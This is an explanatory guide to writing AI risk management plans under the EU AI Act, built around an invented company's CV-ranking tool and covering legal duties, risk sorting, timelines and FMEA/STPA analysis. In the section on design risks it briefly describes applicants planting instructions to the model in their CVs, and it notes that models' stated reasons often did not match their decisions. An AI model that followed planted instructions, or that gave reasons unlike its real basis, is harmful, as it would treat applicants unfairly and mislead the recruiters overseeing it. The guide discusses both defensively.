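# Risk management plans for AI developers: systemic risks, developer-owned risks and risks from customer use

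## What the AI Act requires of a developer, and when

A risk management plan for an AI product describes how the developer will look for harm the product could do, estimate it, reduce it, and keep watch after release. Some of that harm comes from the system itself, some from the way the developer works (an untested update, for example), and some from what customers do with the product. The developer controls the first two far more directly than the third. Makers of medical devices have long written such plans. For AI developers, the main legal reason to write one is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act applies to companies that supply AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

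The running example is an invented company with 60 employees that builds a tool for ranking the job applications for each vacancy. The tool runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which the company licenses from another firm. The company sells the tool to 40 employers, who together handle 200,000 applications a year, an average of 5,000 each.

### Risk, roles, systems and models

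The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page), but it gives no formula for combining the two. If the ranking tool often puts two nearly equal candidates in the wrong order, the harm is frequent but mostly slight. If it also sends applicants to the bottom of the list when their CV shows a long gap for illness, fewer people are harmed, but each of them loses a chance at the job and may be the victim of unlawful discrimination. Volume also matters, because at this company's scale an error that affects one application in a thousand reaches 200 people a year.

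Duties under the Act depend on a company's role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system professionally. In the example, the 60-person company is the provider and the 40 employers are deployers. The applicants, who would bear most of the harm, are neither. One organisation can hold both roles. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters is also a provider, because it puts the tool into service "for own use". Roles can also change after a sale. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general writing assistant into a tool for selecting applicants becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system.

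Which rules a developer has to read depends on whether it builds a model or a system. According to Recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions about the Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. The language model in the example is a general-purpose model. The ranking tool, with its screens, its instructions to the model and its connection to the employers' recruitment software, is a system. The Act's name for a company that builds a system around a model is "downstream provider".

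### Two regimes

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Article 9 sets out the risk management duty for high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 sets out a separate one for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, if the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many medical devices meet this condition. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

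For these systems, Article 9 obliges the provider to run a "risk management system". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, describes this as a continuous process that runs through the system's whole life, with regular review. The process has four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation specify.
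2. It estimates and evaluates the risks of that use, and also those of reasonably foreseeable misuse: use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.
3. It evaluates any further risks that come to light through post-market monitoring, its collection and review of experience with the system after release.
4. It adopts measures against the risks it has identified. The risk that remains afterwards, the residual risk, must be acceptable.

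Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination and the protection of personal data, so the provider of a hiring tool has duties under Article 9 even if the tool cannot injure anyone. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development and design, or by giving customers adequate technical information. For example, the provider can test whether the tool's ranking penalises older applicants and change it if it does, but can do little about an employer who ignores the ranking and rejects older applicants by hand.

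Article 55 applies to far fewer companies than Article 9. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models that can spread through the many products built on them. Whether a model qualifies depends mainly on its capability. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Systemic risks include harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the two articles overlap in subject. But under Article 9 the developer examines one product in a declared use, while under Article 55 it examines a model that other companies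 may build into any number of products it has never seen.

The example company falls under Article 9 alone. Its model supplier falls under Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk, and under Article 9 only if it markets a high-risk system of its own. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two firms that specifies the information, technical access and other help the example company needs to comply. Without such an agreement, a company of 60 people would have little means of learning how the model was trained or where it tends to fail.

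A company that trains a model with systemic risk and also sells its own hiring tool built on that model falls under both regimes. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would then supervise the tool as well. A national authority would normally supervise the example company, which uses someone else's model.

Most developers fall under neither regime. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, lists spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots as applications that face no rules or minimal ones, such as a duty to be transparent. A general-purpose model without systemic risk also falls outside both regimes, though its provider has documentation duties under Article 53. The European Commission cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That figure dates from the preparation of the Commission's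 2021 proposal, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so it is only a rough indication of today's market.

Developers of regulated products need to check which category they fall into, because the law changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped Article 9 from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system that only assists users or makes a service more efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 9(10) lets companies that already run a risk management process under other EU law, such as makers of medical devices, combine it with the one the AI Act requires.

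### System, plan and file

Article 9 requires a risk management system but does not use the term "risk management plan". The closest wording is that the process must be "planned and run" throughout the AI system's life. The provider must also document the process.

- The risk management *system* is the continuous process itself, which the provider carries out for each high-risk AI system.
- The risk management *plan* is the document that sets out in advance how the provider will run that process for one system.
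- The risk management *file* is the collection of records that the process produces, including the plan, the list of risks and the test reports.

A developer could in principle satisfy Article 9 without a document titled "plan", but it would struggle to show that it had planned its risk management process without a written plan. Article 9(8) also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and a dated plan is the obvious place to record them. Article 72 explicitly requires a "post-market monitoring plan", but that plan covers only the period after release.

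### Why the ranking tool is high-risk

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for the recruitment or selection of people. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, describes a tool very similar to the invented one. It compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, rankings or labels such as "high fit", which recruiters use to draw up a shortlist. Although recruiters make the final decision and may overrule the tool, the Commission classifies it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to that decision and could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

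Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the Annex III areas if they pose no significant risk of harm. An exempt system must do one of a few modest jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission's examples show where the line runs:

| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a vacancy | High-risk | Its scores shape who reaches the shortlist |
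| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Proposes interview times | Exempt | It deals only with logistics |
| Helps candidates tailor their own CVs | Outside point 4(a) | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

A system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it performs profiling, which EU data protection law defines as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring people on their career history almost certainly qualifies, which is another reason the example company could not use the exemption. A provider that believes its system is exempt must document that assessment before release and register the system.

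Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The delay is a problem for developers of borderline products. An application-ranking tool is not borderline, so its developer has no reason to wait for further guidance.

### The timetable

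The Act takes effect in stages. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, an online copy of the provision as amended, gives the dates. Those that matter most for risk management are these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 9 and the other main high-risk duties, for the uses in Annex III |
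| 2 August 2028 | The same duties, for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The original Act set two high-risk dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. The European Union explains in the regulation's recitals, the opening statement of reasons, that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what process is adequate, and the legislators judged that keeping the old dates was not worth the extra cost.

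According to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that they would take effect before 2 August 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards were ready, with a fixed date only as a backstop. The final law sets only fixed dates, so if the standards are delayed again, the duties will begin without them unless the legislators intervene again.

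None of this postponed the duties on models, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Providers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025, although Article 111(3) gives them until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025. There were no sanctions in the first year. As the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, have a model withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It calls technical talks with providers its first choice and keeps the formal powers for when talks are not enough. By late November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter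 #115*.

For the example company, the date to plan for is 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so the exemption also covers later sales of the same version. Relying on this exemption would be risky for a product built on another firm's language model, because the supplier may withdraw or replace the model, and adapting the tool to a new one could well be a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, including hiring tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

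With 60 employees, the company is below the EU's limit of 250 for a small or medium-sized enterprise. If it also meets the financial limits, it may submit its technical documentation on a simplified form and scale its quality management system, the company-wide procedures by which a provider makes sure its products comply, to its size. The amendment did not change Article 9, so a small provider has to work through the same four steps as a large one. In White & Case's view, the later deadlines also do "not materially reduce the work required". Much of that work has to be done before the deadline anyway, because Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, and a test for discrimination can only change the design if the company runs it before the design is final.

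## Sorting risks by where they arise

Article 9 requires a provider to identify risks but leaves it to choose how to search for them. One practical method is to sort risks by where their causes lie:

- A *design risk* has its cause in the system itself: its data, model, architecture or interface.
- An *operational risk*, or developer-owned risk, is a risk to people outside the company whose cause lies in how the developer works.
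- A *use risk* has its cause in how customers or other people use the system.

The AI Act does not require providers to sort risks into these groups, but doing so is useful because each group calls for a different kind of search. Testing the ranking tool will reveal many design risks, but it will not reveal that support staff ignore complaints or that recruiters read only the first ten names on the list. To find those problems, the company has to examine its own routines and learn how its customers work.

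The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) divides risks in a similar way. Article 34 requires the largest online platforms to assess risks that stem from the design or functioning of their services, or "from the use made of their services". It has no separate category for risks from how the company works. An AI developer has good reason to add one, because the example company can change its instructions to the language model in minutes, and each change can alter the rankings at all 40 employers.

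### How the groups relate to Article 9(2)

Article 9(2) sorts risks by the conditions of use and by when the provider learns of them. Point (a) concerns the intended purpose, point (b) adds foreseeable misuse, and point (c) covers findings after release. One design risk can appear under all three, with the same cause and remedy each time. If the tool marks down applicants whose CVs show a long gap for illness, it does so both when employers use it as instructed (point (a)) and when an employer misuses it to choose staff for promotion (point (b)). If the company overlooks the fault before release, it may first learn of it from a complaint (point (c)).

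Article 9(2) does not list operational risks separately, but it covers them when a lapse at the company makes the system harm people. A lapse can also change what counts as misuse. Sales material helps define the intended purpose, so if a brochure recommends the tool for deciding which employees to promote, that use may become part of the intended purpose instead of misuse. The company would then have to test the tool for that use.

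Use risks include more than misuse. A recruiter who uses the tool for shortlisting, as intended, creates a use risk by skimming the applications too quickly to notice a wrong score. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard (prEN 18228) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

It is safer for providers to plan measures against foreseeable misuse as well as the risks of intended use, even though Article 9(2) does not clearly require it. Point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which mentions only the intended purpose, so by itself it would not oblige a provider to act on the misuse risks it has estimated. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce, through design, the risks it has identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, including those of misuse. The European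 Commission's *Recital 65* page, which reproduces the legislators' explanation of Article 9, also lists foreseeable misuse among the risks providers should mitigate. A recital is not binding by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Some risk plans use "systemic risk" for a fault built into a system, such as a model that underrates every applicant with an employment gap due to illness. "Systematic" would be the better word, since the fault recurs whenever the same conditions occur.

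The AI Act uses "systemic risk" only for large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's page of definitions describes these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Digital Services Act also uses the term, but for risks from very large platforms and search engines, whether or not they involve an advanced AI model.

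A fault in the ranking tool could harm thousands of applicants without being a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. The company should therefore call it a design risk. If its plan had a chapter on "systemic risks", a reader might conclude that the company provides a general-purpose model, or that it has assessed its supplier's model under Article 55.

### Cause, control and harm

The "owner" of a risk can mean whoever causes it, whoever can reduce it, or whoever suffers the harm, and these are often different people. Suppose some employers export the tool's scores to a spreadsheet and reject everyone below 60 without reading their applications, although the instructions forbid it. The employers cause the risk, the developer can reduce it by leaving numerical scores out of the export, and the applicants suffer the harm. If the plan has a single column headed "owner", someone will probably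 write "customer" in it, and the developer may never consider changing the export.

The plan therefore needs three columns. The labels "design", "operational" and "use" belong in the cause column. The control column should name everyone who can act on the risk and what they can do. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers often do not know how others may use their system. Customers may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer did not foresee.

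The harm column should be more specific than "applicants". Article 9(9) requires providers to consider effects on people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Under the draft standard *AI Risk Management*, these groups can include people whose circumstances make their livelihood depend on a system's decisions. An applicant who has been out of work for a year may fit that description better than one who has a job and wants a different one.

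### A decision rule

The company can sort each risk in six steps:

1. Describe the risk in one sentence that names the people harmed and the events that lead to the harm. If only the company would lose, move the risk to the company's own register and stop.
2. Ask whether a weakness in the system contributes to the harm. If so, record a design cause. Parts bought from suppliers count as part of the system, and an interface that invites misuse counts as a weakness.
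3. Ask whether anything the developer's staff do, or fail to do, when they release, support, sell or secure the system contributes. If so, record an operational cause.
4. Ask whether the behaviour of customers or other people contributes. If so, record a use cause. Careful use in line with the instructions does not count.
5. If there is one cause, file the risk under it. If there are several, list them in a single entry. File it under design if design is one of them, because Article 9(5) puts design measures first, and otherwise under operations.
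6. Name everyone who can reduce the risk and everyone who would suffer the harm. Then check whether Article 9(3) covers the risk.

For five risks of the ranking tool, the result looks like this:

| Risk | Cause | Who can reduce it | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down applicants with a long gap for illness | Design | The company, the model supplier | Applicants who have been ill |
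| The company changes its instructions to the model without repeating its tests, and qualified applicants drop down the list | Operational | The company | Qualified applicants |
| Employers reject everyone who scores below 60, unread | Use | Employers, the company | Applicants with wrongly low scores |
| The supplier alters its model without notice, and the tool starts to misread CVs in some languages | Design | The supplier, the company | Applicants who write in those languages |
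| The tool underrates foreign degrees, support staff close complaints about it, and employers hide the lower half of the list | Design, operational and use; filed under design | The company, the supplier, employers | Applicants with foreign degrees |

The supplier's change is a borderline case. The company's staff did nothing wrong, but the model is part of the system it sells, so the cause lies in the design. If the supplier had announced the change and the staff had ignored the notice, the entry would also need an operational cause.

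People will disagree about other labels too, especially over whether an interface encourages misuse or only allows it. A wrong label does limited harm as long as the other two columns are right.

### One risk with three causes

The risk about foreign degrees shows why several causes should share one entry. Suppose 8,000 of the 200,000 applications a year come from people with foreign degrees, and the tool wrongly places 2,000 of these in the lower half of the list. If the misplaced applications are spread evenly across the 40 employers, and 10 employers hide the lower half, their recruiters never see 500 of them.

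If each cause had a separate entry, the figure of 500 would appear three times, and anyone who added up the entries would get 1,500. A single entry states the harm once and lists the causes beneath it, each with its own measure and a named person responsible. Numbering the causes 5a, 5b and 5c still lets the company list all its operational causes.

Separate entries would also exaggerate the effect of the measures. Suppose new instructions to the model halve the number of misplaced applications, and five of the ten employers start showing the full list after a warning. Either measure alone would cut the 500 unseen applications to 250. Both together would leave 125, because five employers would still not show the full list and each would have half as many misplaced applications as before. If the company added the two reductions of 250 instead, the risk would seem to have disappeared.

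Closing the complaints prolongs the fault, although it does not itself misplace any applicants. If support staff had passed on a complaint at the end of the first month and engineers had fixed the fault at once, about 40 applications would have gone unseen instead of 500.

Splitting the risk can also make it look smaller than it is. The person rating the design fault may assume that recruiters will notice a wrong score, and the person rating the hidden lists may assume that the scores are right. If the risk has a single entry, they have to agree on one set of assumptions.

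### What Article 9(3) leaves out

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, wherever those risks arise. The example company cannot retrain its supplier's model, but it can remove employment dates from CVs before the model processes them, or choose another model. Article 9 therefore still covers the risk to applicants who have been ill, even if the fault began with the supplier.

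Many use risks also fall within the limit, because partial reduction is enough and a clear warning might reduce almost any use risk a little. The limit mainly excludes harm in which the system plays no part, such as when an employer's job advertisement discourages disabled people from applying, so they never reach the tool.

Even when a risk falls within Article 9 because a warning could address it, the provider has to try design first. Under Article 9(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, the provider must reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where appropriate for what design cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training.

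Operational risks are the hardest to classify. Testing an update is part of development on any ordinary reading, but the way support staff handle complaints is harder to describe as development or design, and the Act defines neither word. The company would gain little by arguing that complaint handling is neither, since Article 17 separately requires company-wide procedures.

The Act does not define "reasonably" either, so the company has to make a judgement and defend it. That usually requires analysing the risk first, so the check comes last in the decision rule. Risks that fail the check should stay in the risk management file with the reason for excluding them, because Recital 65 says providers should document and explain their choices of measures, and because a fix that is impractical with today's model may be easy with the next one.

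### Risks to the company

The company loses money if an authority fines it or employers cancel their contracts. It should manage these risks, but in a separate register. The draft standard, *AI Risk Management*, excludes "risk faced by organizations" from its scope. By contrast, ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk in organisations of all kinds, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the organisation's own objectives.

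The European Commission's slide deck *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrasts the Act's definition of risk with one under which an effect can be positive or negative. It also lists ways in which two international AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, do not fit the Act, including their definition of risk and their focus on organisations. A developer that follows either standard still needs a separate analysis of harm to people.

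The two kinds of risk can differ greatly in size. Few of the 500 applicants with foreign degrees would ever learn why nobody called them, so few would complain, and the expected cost to the company might be close to zero. The harm to the applicants is the same whether or not they find out, and the draft standard counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even if the person is unaware of it. A measure can also reduce one risk without reducing the other. Insurance or a contract that passed liability to the employers would reduce the company's losses, but neither would put any of the applicants back on a shortlist.

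A company register lets managers compare technical risks with the company's other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk, describes stating such risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can decide where to spend money. NIST also recommends making AI risk management part of an organisation's wider risk management. The example company can do this by linking the registers, so that an entry for a possible discrimination fine refers to the discrimination risk behind it. It should keep the ratings separate, because otherwise a serious harm to applicants could rank low simply because it would cost the company little.

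### Two other ways to sort

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that contained 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications as of its March 2026 version. Its causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The researchers attributed 42% of the risks they could classify to AI systems and 38% to humans. For the rest, the cause was unclear or was an interaction between the two. About 62% of the risks arose after deployment and 13% before it. These figures describe the risks people have written about and don't measure how often harm occurs.

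Asking about intent is a useful addition to the three-way sorting. One applicant may hide text in a CV to manipulate the model's output, while another accidentally causes an error with an unusual layout. Both create use risks, but only the applicant who hides text is likely to try another trick once the company blocks the first.

However, the causal taxonomy is too coarse for assigning work. An untested update and an employer's automatic rejections would both count as human, unintentional and post-deployment, although the developer must address the first and mainly the employer the second. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy simplifies risks in which people and AI interact, and that they have not tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably. The three-way sorting may also be unreliable, so it makes sense for two people to sort the risks separately and discuss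 where they differ.

The same team's second taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm or hazard into 24 subdomains. The classifications the team reviewed covered an average of eight of these. The list works well as a final check for missed risks. A company preoccupied with bias, for instance, might find that it had forgotten leaks of personal data.

NIST divides harm into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, groups and society, which helps to fill in the column for who suffers. Considering society as a whole might lead the example company to ask what would happen if many employers used the same tool, since one fault could then shut the same people out of much of the job market. Harm to organisations includes lost money and reputation, which belong in the company register when the developer suffers the loss. Ecosystems include supply chains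 and the natural environment, but the draft European standard counts environmental damage as harm only when it can affect people's health or fundamental rights.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's page, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A provider in the EU market still has to cover discrimination, whatever the new version contains.

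### When "customer" becomes an excuse

A developer could disown a problem by labeling it a "use risk". Recital 65 gives a company that wants to avoid the cost of retraining a reason to describe a weakness in its model as misuse by customers. Under the recital, providers are not expected to give a system extra training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse, although they are encouraged to consider it. The recital makes no such exception for faults that appear in intended use.

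Online platforms' risk reports suggest that companies sometimes fail to examine risks from their own design choices. In a commentary on reports under the Digital Services Act, the Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised Snap for presenting disappearing messages only as a benefit and for not assessing "streaks", a game-like feature that research has associated with problematic use. YouTube did consider whether its interface and features could encourage addictive behaviour in children. This is weak evidence about labels, since it concerns two companies under a different law. Both companies also worked from the same legal wording, which names design and use side by side, so the difference between their reports must come from how they applied it.

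The label does not remove the provider's duty under the AI Act. According to Recital 65, providers have to cover misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Article 9(5) also requires them to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of a customer, and the likely context of use. A recruiter with 300 applications and two days to read them will predictably rely on the scores, and the company cannot deal with that risk just by telling recruiters in the instructions to read everything.

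To make use risks harder to disown, the plan can require the company to record which design changes it considered, and why it rejected each one, before it closes a use risk by relying on customers alone. For the employers who reject everyone who scores below 60, the company would have to explain why the export still contains numerical scores. A reviewer can start with the use risks and look for these explanations.

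## Finding the risks in the system's design

Makers of physical products usually look for design risks by tracing how a property of the product could lead to someone being injured. The draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) takes the same approach to AI.

### From hazard to harm

The path has four stages. For an applicant who was ill for two years, they might look like this:

| Stage | Meaning | In the ranking tool |
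|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model treats a long gap between jobs as a sign of a weak candidate |
| Risk scenario | The events that lead from the hazard to a person's exposure to it | The applicant enters true employment dates, and the model lowers the score |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people face one or more hazards | The application stands 140th of 150 in the list that the recruiter is about to use |
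| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or interference with a fundamental right | The applicant loses a fair chance at the job because of an illness |

A team that writes only "bias" in its list of risks has at best named a hazard. It still has to work out who encounters the hazard, how, and what they lose. One hazard can also lead to several scenarios. For example, a model that penalises gaps in employment will penalise parents who stayed at home with children as well as people who were ill.

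The definition of harm is broader than in older product-safety standards. The German testing and standards organisation VDE explains in *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) that the AI Act extends the approach of the medical device standard ISO 14971 from physical safety to fundamental rights. Under the draft, interference with a right does not require material loss or any other detriment. If the tool marks down an applicant for a disability, the draft could count that as harm even if the applicant would have failed anyway for lacking a licence that the job requires. The company therefore cannot dismiss a hazard just by showing that the shortlist would have been the same without it.

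These definitions may change before the standard is final. The German public comment period on *AI Risk Management* closed only on 11 November 2026.

### Sources of design risk

Unrepresentative data is the most familiar source of risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Data that accurately represents the past can also lead a model to repeat past bias. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental CV-rating model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the model on ten years of applications, most of them from men.

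The example company does not train a model, and for systems developed without training, Article 10(6) applies these requirements only to the testing data. It is debatable whether that includes a tool built on another firm's trained model, but Article 10 covers the company's testing data either way. A random sample is often not enough. People with foreign degrees send 4% of the applications, so a random sample of 200 CVs would contain about eight of theirs. If the tool misplaced a quarter of these, testers would see two errors, which could easily be chance. Testers need to deliberately add more CVs from people with foreign degrees.

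Proxies are a second source of discrimination in the data. A proxy is information that stands in for a trait the tool should not use, so discrimination can persist even after names and birth dates are deleted. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites research in which subtle cultural markers were enough to recover applicants' ethnicity from anonymised CVs. Some proxies are also legitimate evidence. Graduation year, for example, indicates both experience and age. *PopResume* (2026) offers a way to separate group differences that arise through job-related qualifications, which may be lawful, from those that arise through proxies. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them.

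Accuracy may differ between groups even when the overall figure looks good. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and its instructions for use to declare that level. If the tool misplaces 25% of applicants with foreign degrees and 5% of everyone else, it makes 11,600 errors in 200,000 applications. The company could truthfully declare 94% accuracy, although accuracy for people with foreign degrees is 75%.

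Combinations of traits matter too. In *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, applicants aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, but within that group the rate was 13.3% for men and 10.4% for women. An analyst who looked only at age would have missed this gap, although it does not prove discrimination, since the men and women may have had different qualifications.

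A more basic risk is that the ranking may not reflect suitability at all. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that few studies have measured whether it does. One reason is that outside auditors rarely have a large set of CVs for which they know the correct ranking.

Feedback loops arise when a system's output shapes its later input. Suppose the company checks the tool against records of whom employers invited to interview. Employers mostly invite people near the top of the tool's list, so the records make its rankings look accurate, and applicants at the bottom get no chance to show otherwise. The Act's recital on data, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes how such loops can gradually amplify existing discrimination. Article 15(4) sets a specific rule for such loops in systems that keep learning after release.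 The example tool doesn't keep learning, but Article 10(2)(f) still requires the company to look for this effect in its testing data.

Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's output, including by manipulating its inputs. A language model receives both the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as text, and may mistake one for the other. Applicants can exploit this by putting instructions to the model in their CVs. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that clearly separating CV content from instructions made models less likely to follow instructions planted in the CV, though the benefit varied between models.

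The interface can mislead even when the model works well. Article 14(4), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. If the tool shows scores of 81.4 and 80.9, recruiters will probably assume that the first applicant is better. But if scores for the same CV vary by three points between runs, a half-point difference doesn't show that. An explanation beside the score may not help, because Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions.

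Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. The company should therefore examine its screens for hazards instead of relying on a warning to recruiters.

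Finally, the tool can inherit faults from the supplier's model. Articles 10, 14 and 15 make no exception for these faults. Article 15(5) mentions attacks on pre-trained components, in which someone tampers with a model before another developer builds on it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

A list of sources tells the company where to look, but not what could go wrong in its own product. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed for hardware in the 1940s, works through a system part by part:

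1. Divide the system into parts or processing steps.
2. For each step, list the ways it could fail to do its job. These are the failure modes.
3. Trace the effect of each failure on the next step, on the final output and on the people concerned.
4. List possible causes, and any existing checks that would catch the failure.
5. Rate the failures, and assign measures to the most serious ones.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide a typical screening tool into five stages. The tool extracts information from the CV and the job description, encodes it as numbers, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. Staff then make the final decision. A piece of the analysis for the four automated stages might look like this:

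| Stage | Failure mode | Effect on the applicant | Possible cause | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Attaches dates to the wrong jobs | Ten years of experience appear as two | Two-column CV layout | None |
| Encoding | Treats a foreign degree as unrelated to the job | Drops into the lower half of the list | Few such degrees in the model's training data | Recruiter, if they read the CV |
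| Scoring | Scores the same CV differently on each run | Rank depends partly on luck | Random variation in the model's output | None |
| Shortlisting | Orders equal scores by time of arrival | Late applicants fall to the second page | Default sorting rule | None |

The last failure has nothing to do with AI, and testing the model alone would not find it. FMEA is good at finding faults like this, which lie in a single part. It is weaker when every part works as its developers intended but the combination still causes harm.

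### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of that kind. It treats safety as a problem of control, and asks who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Its steps are:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. STPA calls these states "hazards", although they are closer to what the draft standard calls hazardous situations.
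2. Draw the control structure: who gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, if it is present, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write a requirement that prevents it.

For the ranking tool, one loss is that a qualified applicant misses a fair chance at a job. The dangerous state is that a recruiter fills the interview slots without considering that person. In the control structure, the company instructs the tool, the tool sends labels and scores to the recruiter, and the recruiter invites or rejects applicants. The drawing shows a gap in the feedback, because recruiters can report errors to the company but rejected applicants, who never see their scores, usually cannot.

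Consider one control action, in which the tool warns the recruiter that it could not read a CV:

- *Missing:* the recruiter takes a low score for a judgement on the applicant.
- *Present:* the tool warns about a CV that it read correctly, and a busy recruiter skips it.
- *Wrong time:* the warning appears after the recruiter has filled the interview slots.
- *Wrong duration:* the warning stays on screen after the applicant has sent a readable copy.

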